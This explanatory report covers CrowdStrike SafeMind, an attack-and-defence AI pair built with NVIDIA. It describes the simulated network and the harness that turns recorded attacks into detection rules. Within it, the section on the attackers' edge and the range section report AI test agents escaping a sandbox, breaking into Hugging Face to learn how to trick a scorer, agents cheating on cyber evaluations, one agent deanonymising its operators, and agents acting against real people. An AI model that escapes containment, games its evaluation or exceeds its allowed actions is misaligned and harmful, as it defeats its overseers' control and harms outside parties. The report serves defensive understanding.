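# CrowdStrike SafeMind, the paired attack and defence AI built with NVIDIA

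## What CrowdStrike and NVIDIA announced, and why

CrowdStrike SafeMind is a family of AI models and agent software for cybersecurity that the American security company CrowdStrike built with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its two models are Red Tempest, which attacks a computer network as an intruder would, and Blue Solano, which writes rules that would have caught the attack. The attacks take place in an isolated, simulated copy of an organisation's computing environment, which the companies call a digital twin or a cyber range. Once a new rule is in place, Red Tempest attacks again.

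CrowdStrike announced SafeMind on 1 September 2026 at Fal.Con, its annual conference in Las Vegas, where its chief executive, George Kurtz, appeared on stage with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA. In the launch release, CrowdStrike (2026) listed the two models together with their harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and checks. SafeMind's harnesses can also run models from other companies. CrowdStrike plans to run SafeMind inside Falcon, its security platform, and to give the standalone models only to vetted users. It advertised SafeMind as more accurate and far cheaper than general-purpose models, based on its own evaluations.

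### The companies and their roles

On the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) announced the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, the research group behind SafeMind. The lab brings together AI researchers, incident responders and "offensive operators", people who break into networks with permission. Its main inputs are the trillions of events Falcon collects from customers' machines each day and fifteen years of records from real investigations. CrowdStrike puts most weight on the investigation records because an analyst has already established what each attack was and what stopped it, which gives a model a confirmed answer to learn from.

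CrowdStrike also calls the lab the first frontier research organisation for "cyberdefense and AI safety". Researchers normally use "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The SafeMind release uses the phrase for something much narrower, a system that finds ways into a network and then closes them.

CrowdStrike names NVIDIA as its "AI design partner", and NVIDIA supplies Nemotron, the family of models CrowdStrike started from. For the published test, NVIDIA also helped build a simulated network that copies its own computing infrastructure. NVIDIA is a CrowdStrike customer too. Huang told Kurtz on stage that CrowdStrike was "my No. 1 cybersecurity provider", according to CRN's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Any results NVIDIA publishes about SafeMind therefore concern a product that runs on its own models and chips, made by a company that protects its network. CoreWeave,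 which rents out computing power for AI, provides the machines for training and running the models.

It is unclear whether both models were built with Nemotron. In its release, CrowdStrike describes "the models", apparently both, as built with it. NVIDIA (2026), in its account of the keynote, ties only the defensive side to Nemotron, naming Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3 Super. Neither announcement names the particular model underneath Red Tempest.

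The partnership is much older than SafeMind. In March 2024 CrowdStrike (2024) announced a collaboration to bring NVIDIA's AI software to Falcon's data. A year later CrowdStrike (2025) reported that its AI assistant, Charlotte AI, sorted alerts twice as fast as at launch, with half the computing resources, when it ran on NVIDIA software. The partnership extended to Nemotron that October, when CrowdStrike (2025) described a plan to train the models with data from its own experts, for customers to use in their own agents. In March 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) presented a design that builds Falcon's protection into OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for enforcing policies on agents. On 3 June CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it had hired Bartley Richardson from NVIDIA, where he had led engineering for agentic and cybersecurity AI. Richardson now heads the lab. He had been at CrowdStrike for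 barely three months when SafeMind appeared, though Kurtz told the audience that the two companies' teams had made it in only "a number of months".

### How a company defends its network

A company that uses a product like Falcon installs sensors, small programs that run on its laptops and servers. They record which programs start, which machines connect to each other and who logs in. This data is called telemetry. There is too much of it for anyone to read, so specialists called detection engineers write detection rules, which are queries that search the telemetry and raise an alert when they match suspicious behaviour. An analyst then decides whether the alert points to an intrusion or is a false positive, meaning that harmless activity set it off.

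Writing a good rule is hard because an intrusion may contain nothing malicious in itself. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), its yearly survey of attacks on its customers and others, found that 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. In one case, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER persuaded an employee of an American law firm to let it onto a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. About two and a half minutes later, the group had downloaded WinSCP, a common file-transfer tool. A firewall blocked the connection, and within ten seconds the group had switched to Google Drive. CrowdStrike's threat hunters caught the activity before the group had finished copying the data out.

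Every program in that story has legitimate uses. A rule that flagged every use of WinSCP would overwhelm analysts with false positives at any firm whose staff rely on it. A useful rule has to detect a combination of events, perhaps a remote-help session followed minutes later by a newly downloaded transfer tool on the same machine. It should also still work if the next intruder uses a different tool.

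To find out whether a detection rule works, someone has to attack the network. Large organisations therefore keep or hire a red team, which attacks the network with permission, and a blue team, which defends it. NVIDIA describes the usual exercise in a technical post on SafeMind. The red team carries out an attack, and the blue team examines the telemetry it left. Detection engineers then write or change rules, and the red team attacks again to test them. People hand over the work manually at each step, which takes time and limits how many rounds the teams can run and how many variations of an attack they can try.

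SafeMind's purpose is to take those handoffs away. Justin Boitano, who runs enterprise computing at NVIDIA, gave a plain account of the idea in an interview in SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity gets its own model family* (2026). The red agent looks for ways into the simulated network to steal data. The blue agent then writes rules "that would have detected or prevented" the attack, and the repetition hardens the network. (SiliconANGLE's video arm was a paid media partner of the conference.)

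### What kind of AI this is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on their own computers, and customers send in text and get text back. Nemotron is a family of open-weight models, which means NVIDIA publishes their parameters so that anyone can run them on their own machines and train them further. Further training on chosen data or tasks is called post-training, and CrowdStrike used it to make Blue Solano from Nemotron 3 Super.

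NVIDIA argues that by starting from open weights, CrowdStrike could post-train on its own threat data without sending it to an outside provider, and that defenders can inspect the model they use. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this argument, since it gives its models away and sells the hardware they run on. In the launch release, Huang predicted that cyber defence would become one of the "most compute-intensive applications of AI".

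Kurtz told the conference that SafeMind was a frontier-class model that CrowdStrike had built and trained, not an assistant "baked into someone else's intelligence". That is generous to CrowdStrike, at least for Blue Solano, whose general ability with language and code comes from NVIDIA's training. CrowdStrike added the security expertise. The harness, which Huang called an "exoskeleton" for the language model, matters as well. He pointed out that it can have a different shape for each field. On its page about the lab, CrowdStrike says the harness's jobs include choosing which model handles each task and applying the safety controls.

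The trade press article *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI* (Mboizi, 2026) also calls the system "dual-use", a term that often describes civilian technology with military applications. Here it means that skill at finding a way into a network is as useful to an attacker as to a security tester, which is most obvious with Red Tempest.

### The gap that Kurtz described

In his keynote, Kurtz gave the companies' reason for building SafeMind: "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't". Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, similarly told SiliconANGLE that frontier models had "really benefited the adversary".

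There is good evidence that attackers had access to AI. CrowdStrike's threat survey describes a criminal group, PUNK SPIDER, that used scripts written by Google's Gemini to steal passwords from backup databases. On the forums CrowdStrike monitors, users mostly discussed the same commercial models that everyone else uses, and discussed models tuned for crime much less.

Some defenders, including CrowdStrike, had access to advanced AI models, so the claim that they had none is wrong as it stands. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to launch partners, including CrowdStrike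 and NVIDIA, and to over 40 other organisations for defensive work. OpenAI also picked CrowdStrike for its programme of vetted access for defenders, according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Selected for OpenAI’s Trusted Access for Cyber Program*.

In April, CrowdStrike wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post from the day of the announcement, that frontier models gave defenders an advantage "that did not exist a year ago". It also described a division of labour: "Anthropic builds the model. CrowdStrike secures AI where it executes." But five months later it was launching its own models. It also kept working with AI companies, and announced closer work with OpenAI at the same conference.

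A narrower version of Kurtz's complaint is better supported, and the best evidence for it is a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, which runs a public repository of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how AI agents carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. They uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let them run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

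Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models could install packages through software called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of the test environment.

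Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request, and Forlini (2026) summarised their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers by illegitimate means, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

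The defenders' experience bears most directly on SafeMind. To reconstruct the intrusion, Hugging Face had to give a model the attackers' real commands and code. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it estimated would usually take days. A defender with access to frontier AI may therefore still have its requests refused while investigating an attack. A security company that trains its own models can decide which requests they refuse.

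CrowdStrike was one of OpenAI's outside advisers from the early days of the response to the break-in. But the break-in is very unlikely to have been the origin of SafeMind, which launched only about six weeks after OpenAI's admission, less than the "number of months" that Kurtz mentioned.

### The threat figures

NVIDIA wrote in its account of the launch keynote that AI-enabled attacks had risen 89% in the past year and that the fastest "breakout time" had reached 27 seconds. Both figures come from the *2026 Global Threat Report*, which CrowdStrike published in February 2026 and covers 2025.

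The first number is, in the report, an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that use AI somewhere in their work. CrowdStrike's (2026) press release changed this in its headline to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", and NVIDIA's version follows the headline. But under the report's wording, a group that uses a chatbot to translate its phishing messages and then breaks in with a stolen password is an AI-enabled adversary, and its attacks can count towards the total even if AI played no part in the intrusion itself.

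In a summary of the report, CrowdStrike (2026) defined breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. It matters because an intrusion is easiest to contain while it is still on one machine. The average for eCrime, CrowdStrike's word for attacks by criminals rather than states, was 98 minutes in 2021, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The 27 seconds is the fastest single case. CrowdStrike links the latest fall to AI in its press release, but the average has dropped every year since 2021, and the figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of criminals becoming more practised.

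NVIDIA concluded from the 27 seconds that a response at human speed amounts to "documentation". An analyst certainly cannot read an alert and act on it in that time, but that fact most directly supports automatic blocking. A loop that writes detection rules helps against so fast an intruder only if the right rule is already in place, so the main question about SafeMind is how many kinds of attack it can work through in advance.

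In the report, CrowdStrike was less alarmed about AI in 2025 than it was at the launch. It wrote that AI mostly improved methods attackers already had, and that groups had evidently not taken up autonomous agents at scale. It examined LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian group FANCY BEAR that uses a language model to generate its commands, and found it not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. These findings predate Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, and CrowdStrike did expect the more skilled groups to move towards attacks with little human supervision.

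Whether they will do so in the form that the security industry has in mind is less certain. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, thinks CrowdStrike's bet on specialised models defensible and the simulated network the most promising part of it. But in Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, he described a whole field, CrowdStrike included, preparing for attacks that "have not fully arrived". The vivid cases so far, he observed, have been as much about "models misbehaving under test as adversaries wielding them". (Futurum does paid work for technology companies, including some that the article discusses.)

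Montenegro's alternative is an AI agent that does serious damage through actions it had permission to take. For example, a company might let an agent approve refunds, and someone might manipulate it into approving thousands of bad ones. Because the agent would be using its own account and the intended program, telemetry from the machines would look normal, and a rule that detects intruders would not be triggered. A red agent that searches for ways to break in would also miss this weakness, unless the simulated network included the refund process and the limits on who may approve what.

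## The simulated network and the attacking agent

The cyber range in SafeMind's published test simulates NVIDIA's computing infrastructure. NVIDIA first described that infrastructure in plain language, leaving out sensitive details. AI agents then helped turn the description into a working network, isolated from real systems and fitted with Falcon sensors. An attack on this network therefore produces the same kinds of telemetry as an attack on one of CrowdStrike's customers.

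NVIDIA called the simulated network a "digital twin" in its account of the keynote. Engineers usually use that term for a model kept up to date with data from the real object, and NVIDIA has described no such link here. The phrase in its technical post, "representative environment", fits better. The simulation reproduces what NVIDIA's staff wrote down, and people tend to omit things they have forgotten, such as an old test server or a former employee's account, which are the kinds of things intruders look for.

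NVIDIA had good reason to leave out the sensitive details, since an attacking agent explores whatever it can reach. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. According to a summary in *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures.

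The range also has to contain the attacking agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from an OpenAI test environment. The AI Security Institute has since disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people and organisations. NVIDIA describes its range as isolated but does not explain how.

Outsiders can't judge how realistic the range is. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved away from "capture the flag" exercises, self-contained hacking puzzles that are simpler than a real network and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute wanted defensive tools, a variety of operating systems and a realistic layout of connections. NVIDIA's range has Falcon's sensors as defensive tools. For the other two, outsiders have to rely on NVIDIA's security experts, who reviewed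 the network and the routes through it for realism. These experts know the original network better than any outsider could, but they were judging a simulation that their own employer had specified. NVIDIA has not published their findings or the number of machines in the range.

Every attack and every test of a detection rule took place on this one network. This makes comparisons between versions of the defensive system fairer, because none had an easier network to defend. It also means that an unrealistic feature of the network could affect all the results.

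### Scoring an attack from the records

To measure how far an attack had got, NVIDIA set milestones that it could check in the action trace, a log of each step the agent took, and in the telemetry from the Falcon sensors. The agent's own reports of its progress did not count. NVIDIA has not published the milestones, but one might be a login to a particular server.

One reason to score an attack this way is that agents' own reports are unreliable. A language model can report that a command worked when it failed, and some models also cheat. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reviewer who reads the trace can see how an agent reached a milestone, although records don't stop the agent from using a shortcut that exists only in the test.

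The second reason is that the defensive side works from the same records. If the agent reported a failed database copy as successful, Blue Solano would try to write a rule for events that never happened. With both records, the system can also find steps that appear in the trace but left nothing in the telemetry. No detection rule can catch those steps until someone changes what the sensors collect.

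### The promised copy of each customer's network

CrowdStrike is promising each customer a copy of that customer's own environment, which is more ambitious than NVIDIA's range. Montenegro reported that the company called it an "enterprise clone". Villamil (2026), in *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con*, wrote that the copy sits inside NVIDIA's simulation technology, though neither company's announcement names a simulation product. Neither company has published a test on a customer's copy.

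The fullest public description of what a simulated network would contain comes from Chris Ebley, chief technology officer of Blackwood, a reseller and CrowdStrike partner. In CRN's *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (2026), he pointed out that CrowdStrike already holds most of the necessary data about its customers. That data covers their identities, directory systems (central registers of accounts and what each may do), endpoints (laptops and servers), configurations, software and vulnerabilities.

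Accounts matter as much as machines in the simulated network, because an intruder who steals a help-desk employee's password can go wherever that employee's permissions allow. If the simulated network gives the account too few permissions, the red agent will miss a route that exists in the real company. Extra permissions will lead it to find a route that doesn't exist, and the defenders will spend time closing it.

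Ebley's account also implies a different method from the one used to build NVIDIA's range. NVIDIA staff described their network in words, and other NVIDIA staff checked the result. A customer's copy would be built from data that Falcon has already collected, presumably with much less human review, since CrowdStrike has thousands of customers. That data would include some things a written description misses, such as the forgotten test server if it has a sensor, but machines without sensors might be missing. The published test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a customer's copy would be.

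Partners like the idea because the alternative is to attack the real network. To prove that an intruder could get in, a tester has to work through the exploit chain, the series of weaknesses that lead from one system to the next, and each step can crash a server or corrupt data. "We already know all this, so we don't have to do it for real," Ebley told CRN. Blackwood stands to gain if SafeMind sells. On its page about the lab, CrowdStrike likewise says it uses ranges so that AI can attack and defend "without risking production".

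A live test has the great advantage of running on the real network. A copy loses some details that are easy to overlook. A real company's network is full of harmless activity, as staff install software, move files and log in from hotels, and a rule that triggers no alerts on a quiet copy may raise hundreds of false positives on the original. NVIDIA concedes that its range had only limited traffic of this kind. Real networks also change every day, so a copy goes out of date unless someone keeps refreshing it, and CrowdStrike has not said how often it would do so.

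Montenegro praised the copy on one condition, "if it works as described". He argues that an AI system reasons unreliably about a network it knows little about, and that supplying that context is usually the hard and expensive part. That seems right. The copy can be useful without being perfect, because a route that the red agent finds in it can be checked against the real configuration before anyone acts. A failure to find a route in the copy is harder to rely on, because the real network may still have one.

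### How the attacking harness works

The attack begins with what NVIDIA calls a "threat-informed objective", a goal based on what real intruders try to do. The harness around the attacking model then selects a route through the network and follows it, while the action trace and the Falcon sensors record each step. After the defenders add a new rule, the harness receives information about the rule and its alerts and searches for another route to the same goal.

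NVIDIA lists three sub-agents (agents that each handle part of a larger job) within the harness, named Recon, Assault and Compromise. The names suggest that one surveys the network, another breaks in and the third takes control of what the attack has reached, but NVIDIA has not explained how they divide the work. On the defensive side, NVIDIA separates rule writing from the longer job of running the investigation so that a specialised model can concentrate on the rules. The attacking side may be split for a similar reason.

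NVIDIA's experts reviewed the "threat paths" as well as the network, and the harness "selected" a path, which suggests that the people who built the range knew at least some of the routes through it beforehand. This is sensible for testing detection rules, because the defenders need a realistic attack whose steps are known. But it would limit what the published test can show about the attacker. An agent that follows a route its designers had in mind has not shown that it can find one nobody knew about, which is what a customer would want from Red Tempest.

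NVIDIA doesn't name the model that drove these attacks, and its technical post refers throughout to the "red-agent harness". The model was probably Red Tempest, because NVIDIA's keynote account describes the work as testing "the CrowdStrike SafeMind models and harnesses". However, CrowdStrike's harnesses can also run other companies' models.

### What is known about Red Tempest

CrowdStrike's launch release describes Red Tempest in one line, as an offensive model "built for advanced attack scenarios, emulating AI adversaries". As of early December 2026, the model appears to have no public model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's design, test results and limits. CrowdStrike has not published the model's size or any score for its attacks. The performance figures it advertised at launch are for detection, remediation and cost.

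Other sources don't settle whether Red Tempest, like Blue Solano, is based on Nemotron. CrowdStrike repeats on its lab page that it builds "SafeMind models" from Nemotron, and SiliconANGLE reported that both models are post-trained on it. Montenegro, like NVIDIA, mentions Nemotron only for the defensive model when he introduces the pair. CrowdStrike's statement probably deserves more weight, since the company made the model and nobody has contradicted its claim. NVIDIA may have had less to say about the attacking model or preferred not to advertise Nemotron as a base for hacking tools.

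The training data is only slightly clearer. CrowdStrike lists telemetry, investigation records, threat intelligence and notes by the analysts who monitor customers' networks, but the list covers SafeMind as a whole. Villamil wrote that Red Tempest learned partly from the investigation records. These would show a model what successful intruders did, although largely as investigators reconstructed it afterwards. Records from CrowdStrike's own offensive operators, with every command and its result, would be an obvious addition, but the company doesn't list them. NVIDIA has published far more about the defensive model, including its training steps and the number of examples.

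The name Red Tempest is ambiguous, since CrowdStrike calls it a model in one answer on its lab page and SafeMind's "red team agent harness" in another. The second answer concerns its first commercial use, reviewing customers' code, which CrowdStrike describes as "one model-harness configuration". If CrowdStrike publishes an offensive score, it will need to specify which model and harness produced it.

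A company has good reason to keep the details of an attacking model private, but publishing the model's success rate on a standard cyber range would help an intruder very little. Outside testers already publish such results for models that are at least as dangerous.

### How general-purpose models do on simulated networks

The best public comparison is with the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute. These are simulated networks, built by experts, with a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. The model starts with initial access to the network. In an earlier description, the institute acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

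The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route that nobody planted. The builders identified the likely threats to the network before designing it to resist them.

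On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
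| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the attackers. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Testing without safeguards is still right for a comparison with Red Tempest, because CrowdStrike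 built that model to attack. The setup error occurred even though specialists spent months on the range and a government agency reviewed its design. CrowdStrike would have to avoid such errors in copies of many customers' networks.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a second evaluator, Irregular, reports a similar jump on different tests. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

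These results suggest roughly how fast a loop like SafeMind's could run. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, one agent working without a break could complete about eleven attacks on a network like Zero Energy in a week, for under $2,000. Many agents could work at once on separate copies of the network, and an agent that already knows the network might be much faster. NVIDIA has not published the time or cost of an attack in its own range.

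They also show how much a test of a network depends on the attacker. If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, every attack on Zero Energy would have failed, and it might have concluded that the network was secure. Until CrowdStrike publishes a comparable score for Red Tempest, a customer whose network withstands it won't know whether the network is secure or the attacker is weak.

Red Tempest's strength can't be inferred from its base model either. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Red Tempest began as a Nemotron model, it may have started about as far behind. But the institute's comparison did not include Nemotron, and CrowdStrike's training and harness could have made up some or all of the difference.

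## How a recorded attack becomes a detection rule

After an attack on the simulated network, the defensive harness receives the attacking agent's action trace and the telemetry from Falcon's sensors. NVIDIA also mentions "broader attack context", which it doesn't define. The harness also has information about the available data sources, as well as CrowdStrike's expertise in writing detection rules.

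SafeMind's defensive side starts with a record of what the attacker did. Investigators of a real intrusion have to infer this from telemetry, as Hugging Face's staff did with their 17,000 events, and they may get it wrong. Starting with a record is reasonable for a system that writes rules for known attacks, but it means NVIDIA's test doesn't show how well the system would investigate an unknown one.

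### Finding the gap

Nemotron 3 Ultra runs the investigation. It compares the trace with the telemetry, reconstructs as much of the attack as the records allow, and identifies which steps triggered an existing rule. Some steps will have left clear telemetry without triggering any rule, and a new rule can cover these. Ultra then plans the work and calls the tools it needs. To write or repair a rule, it uses a version of Nemotron 3 Super that CrowdStrike trained for the purpose.

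NVIDIA says this second model powers SafeMind's "rule-generation sub-agent". It appears to be Blue Solano, since both come from Super. NVIDIA describes no comparable training for Ultra. So the model that CrowdStrike advertises seems to have the narrower job, while one of NVIDIA's general-purpose models decides what happened and what the defences missed, which is the work closest to an investigator's.

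This process produces a query. CrowdStrike's *Correlation Rules*, a documentation page for Falcon users, explains that a custom rule is usually a search that Falcon runs on a schedule. The rule's creator sets how often it runs and how far back it searches. CrowdStrike tells users to make the search window at least as long as the interval between runs, because a rule that runs every hour but searches only the last thirty minutes will miss half of what happens. The `correlate()` function connects several events into one pattern. Neither company has said that SafeMind's rules take exactly this form, but the rule-writing model learned to write queries for LogScale, the search system whose functions these rules use.

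### The six mechanisms

NVIDIA credits the harness with six mechanisms. Three of them help the models produce a sound draft, and the other three test it.

The schema knowledge base is a tool for looking up what Falcon's sensors record, what each field is called and how to write a valid query. Without it, language models tend to make up plausible field names. If the sensors stored a program's name in `program`, a model might well write `process_name` because another product's documentation used that name. The query would then fail, or it might run and find nothing, which is worse because an analyst could conclude that there was no attack.

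Telemetry grounding guards against invented connections by tying the models' account of the attack to events that someone can find in the records. Suppose an employee opened a spreadsheet a minute before the intruder logged in. To make its account coherent, a model may wrongly say that the spreadsheet let the intruder in, and a rule based on that account would search for something that had no part in the attack.

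With specialised authoring, the fine-tuned Super writes the rule outside what NVIDIA calls the "longer orchestration context". A model's context is the text it is working from, and after Ultra has reconstructed a long attack, that text may include thousands of events, failed searches and abandoned plans. Errors here would probably come from distraction, which is less of a risk when a model receives only the relevant events and a clear request.

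Once a draft exists, SafeMind checks it with a linter, a program that examines the text of code without running it. The linter rejects drafts with syntax errors or unsupported fields, and any rule tied to a specific IP address, machine, user or subnet (a block of addresses). Such a rule is fitted to one attack, and an intruder can evade it by using a different machine. Other AI systems for writing rules have had a similar weakness. The 2026 paper *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* compared its own system with an earlier one, LLMCloudHunter, which turns written threat reports into rules. LLMCloudHunter relied heavily on indicators of compromise (specific traces of a known attack, such as an address or a file's fingerprint), and this limited how many rules it produced.

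The linter's ban on specific names rules out some good rules that name a machine. A company with one payroll server may want an alert whenever anyone outside the finance department logs in to it, but the linter in NVIDIA's test would apparently reject that rule. The ban is in tension with CrowdStrike's promise to copy each customer's own network, because much of the value of such a copy lies in knowing which machines matter. CrowdStrike may relax the ban in the product, but it hasn't said so.

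Replay, the fifth mechanism, runs the draft rule over the recorded telemetry and rejects it if it matches nothing. This catches rules that read well but don't work. Replay is the most trustworthy of the six mechanisms because its result doesn't depend on a model's assessment. But it doesn't test for false alarms, so a rule that raised an alert every time any program started would pass.

The final check is supposed to stop a rule like that. A separate judge with a fresh context considers whether the rule describes the behaviour in the attack, is robust and combines several signals appropriately. The fresh context matters because a model that has just argued for a rule still has those arguments in its context. NVIDIA doesn't name the judge, which is presumably another language model. The judge's approval is weaker evidence than a match on replay.

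Human detection engineers already do most of this, and NVIDIA presents the six as automated versions of their practices. Combining them is less common. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules, lists half a dozen earlier projects and concludes that they covered writing or evaluating individual rules, not the whole job.

When a draft fails a check, the harness returns structured feedback to the defensive agents, which correct the rule and resubmit it. For instance, the linter might flag an unsupported field, while a failed replay would show that the query found no events. NVIDIA has not published a limit on the number of attempts. Too many could produce a rule that matches only the recorded attack, because each round reveals a little more about that recording. Even with all six mechanisms, fewer than half of the generated rules detected the recorded attack in NVIDIA's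 test.

### A worked example

The attack, machine and rules in the following example are invented, and the rules are written in pseudocode, not Falcon's query language.

An intruder poses as technical support and persuades an employee to open a remote-help session. During the session the intruder downloads a file-transfer tool called FileMover, opens it from the desktop and connects it to a server outside the company. No existing rule raises an alert. The rule writer's first draft is:

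```
ALERT WHEN
    machine is "LAPTOP-17"
    AND program is "FileMover"
```

The draft would have caught this attack, but the linter rejects it before replay because it names a machine. The feedback recommends describing what the intruder did. The second draft is:

```
ALERT WHEN
    the remote-help program starts a second program
    AND the second program is less than one hour old
    AND the second program connects to an outside address
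```

This version names no machine or tool, so it passes the linter. On replay it matches nothing. The writer had assumed that the remote-help program started FileMover, but the intruder double-clicked its icon, so the telemetry lists the Windows desktop as the program that started it. The harness returns the failure, and the writer looks at the events again:

```
ALERT WHEN, on one machine and within 15 minutes,
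    someone outside the company opens a remote-help session
    THEN a program downloaded during that session starts
    THEN that program connects to an outside address
```

The third draft matches the recording. The judge also approves it, because it combines three events and would still work if the next intruder used a different tool.

An intruder can avoid the rule by waiting twenty minutes before opening the tool, or by uploading the files through a browser already on the laptop. Replaying the same recording would never expose either weakness, though a new attack might.

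### Alerts from harmless activity

The third draft would also flag legitimate work. If an outside firm runs the company's help desk, a technician who downloads a printer utility during a remote session and lets it check for updates will produce all three events in the order that triggers the rule. If the firm opens 200 remote sessions a day and one in ten includes something like this, the rule will raise about 20 false positives a day. With 50 rules this noisy, analysts would face about 1,000 false positives a day.

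NVIDIA writes in its technical post that defenders need to validate new rules "against normal enterprise activity", but none of the six mechanisms clearly does this. Replay uses telemetry from the attack, and the judge's estimate of how often a pattern occurs in a working office is only a guess. NVIDIA measured noise in its test, but only against the limited harmless activity in its simulated network.

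CrowdStrike is well placed to fix this because it holds its customers' real telemetry. Before enabling each new query, it could run the query over a month of a customer's records and count the matches. Some matches might be real intrusions, so an analyst would have to check a sample, but even a rough count would identify the worst rules. Neither company has described such a step.

The number of rules is also a problem. According to CrowdStrike's documentation, a customer can have at most 750 active rules and scheduled searches, with no more than 30 running at once. A system that adds several rules after every attack could reach 750 quickly, while human detection engineers might take years. Someone would then have to merge or retire old rules, and NVIDIA hasn't described a step for that either. Each run of a rule can also produce at most 50 alerts, so a very noisy rule could hide a real intrusion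 among false alarms or leave it out altogether.

### Who approves a rule

In NVIDIA's test, the harness sent each rule that passed validation to the detection engine. For the live-fire test, which pitted the rules against new attacks, every passing rule went live "verbatim". This was right for an experiment, because edits by a human expert would have made it impossible to tell how good the system's own rules were. The simulated network was isolated, so a bad rule could do little harm.

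CrowdStrike and NVIDIA have described SafeMind's independence on a customer's network differently. In its launch release, CrowdStrike contrasted SafeMind with frontier labs, which it said can only tell defenders about a risk, and described harnesses that can "autonomously act on risk". NVIDIA ended its technical post with advice to keep "security experts controlling scenarios, guardrails, and use of validated outputs". One CrowdStrike partner interviewed by CRN expected something closer to NVIDIA's description, a tool that lets analysts fix problems instead of giving them "more work".

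These statements are compatible if the experts set limits in advance and the harness acts within them. CrowdStrike's page about the lab lists permissions and safety controls among a harness's functions, which would allow for that. But neither company has said whether a person approves each rule before it goes live on a customer's system, or which actions a harness may take without approval.

Falcon can support either arrangement. A rule can be a draft, unpublished or published. The unpublished state exists for review and testing, so a human reviewer could stop a rule there. CrowdStrike also offers a module for Ansible, a tool for automating IT administration, that lets customers skip this review by creating and publishing a rule in one operation. Approval is therefore largely a matter of policy, and a customer should ask what SafeMind's default will be.

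### Detecting an attack and stopping it

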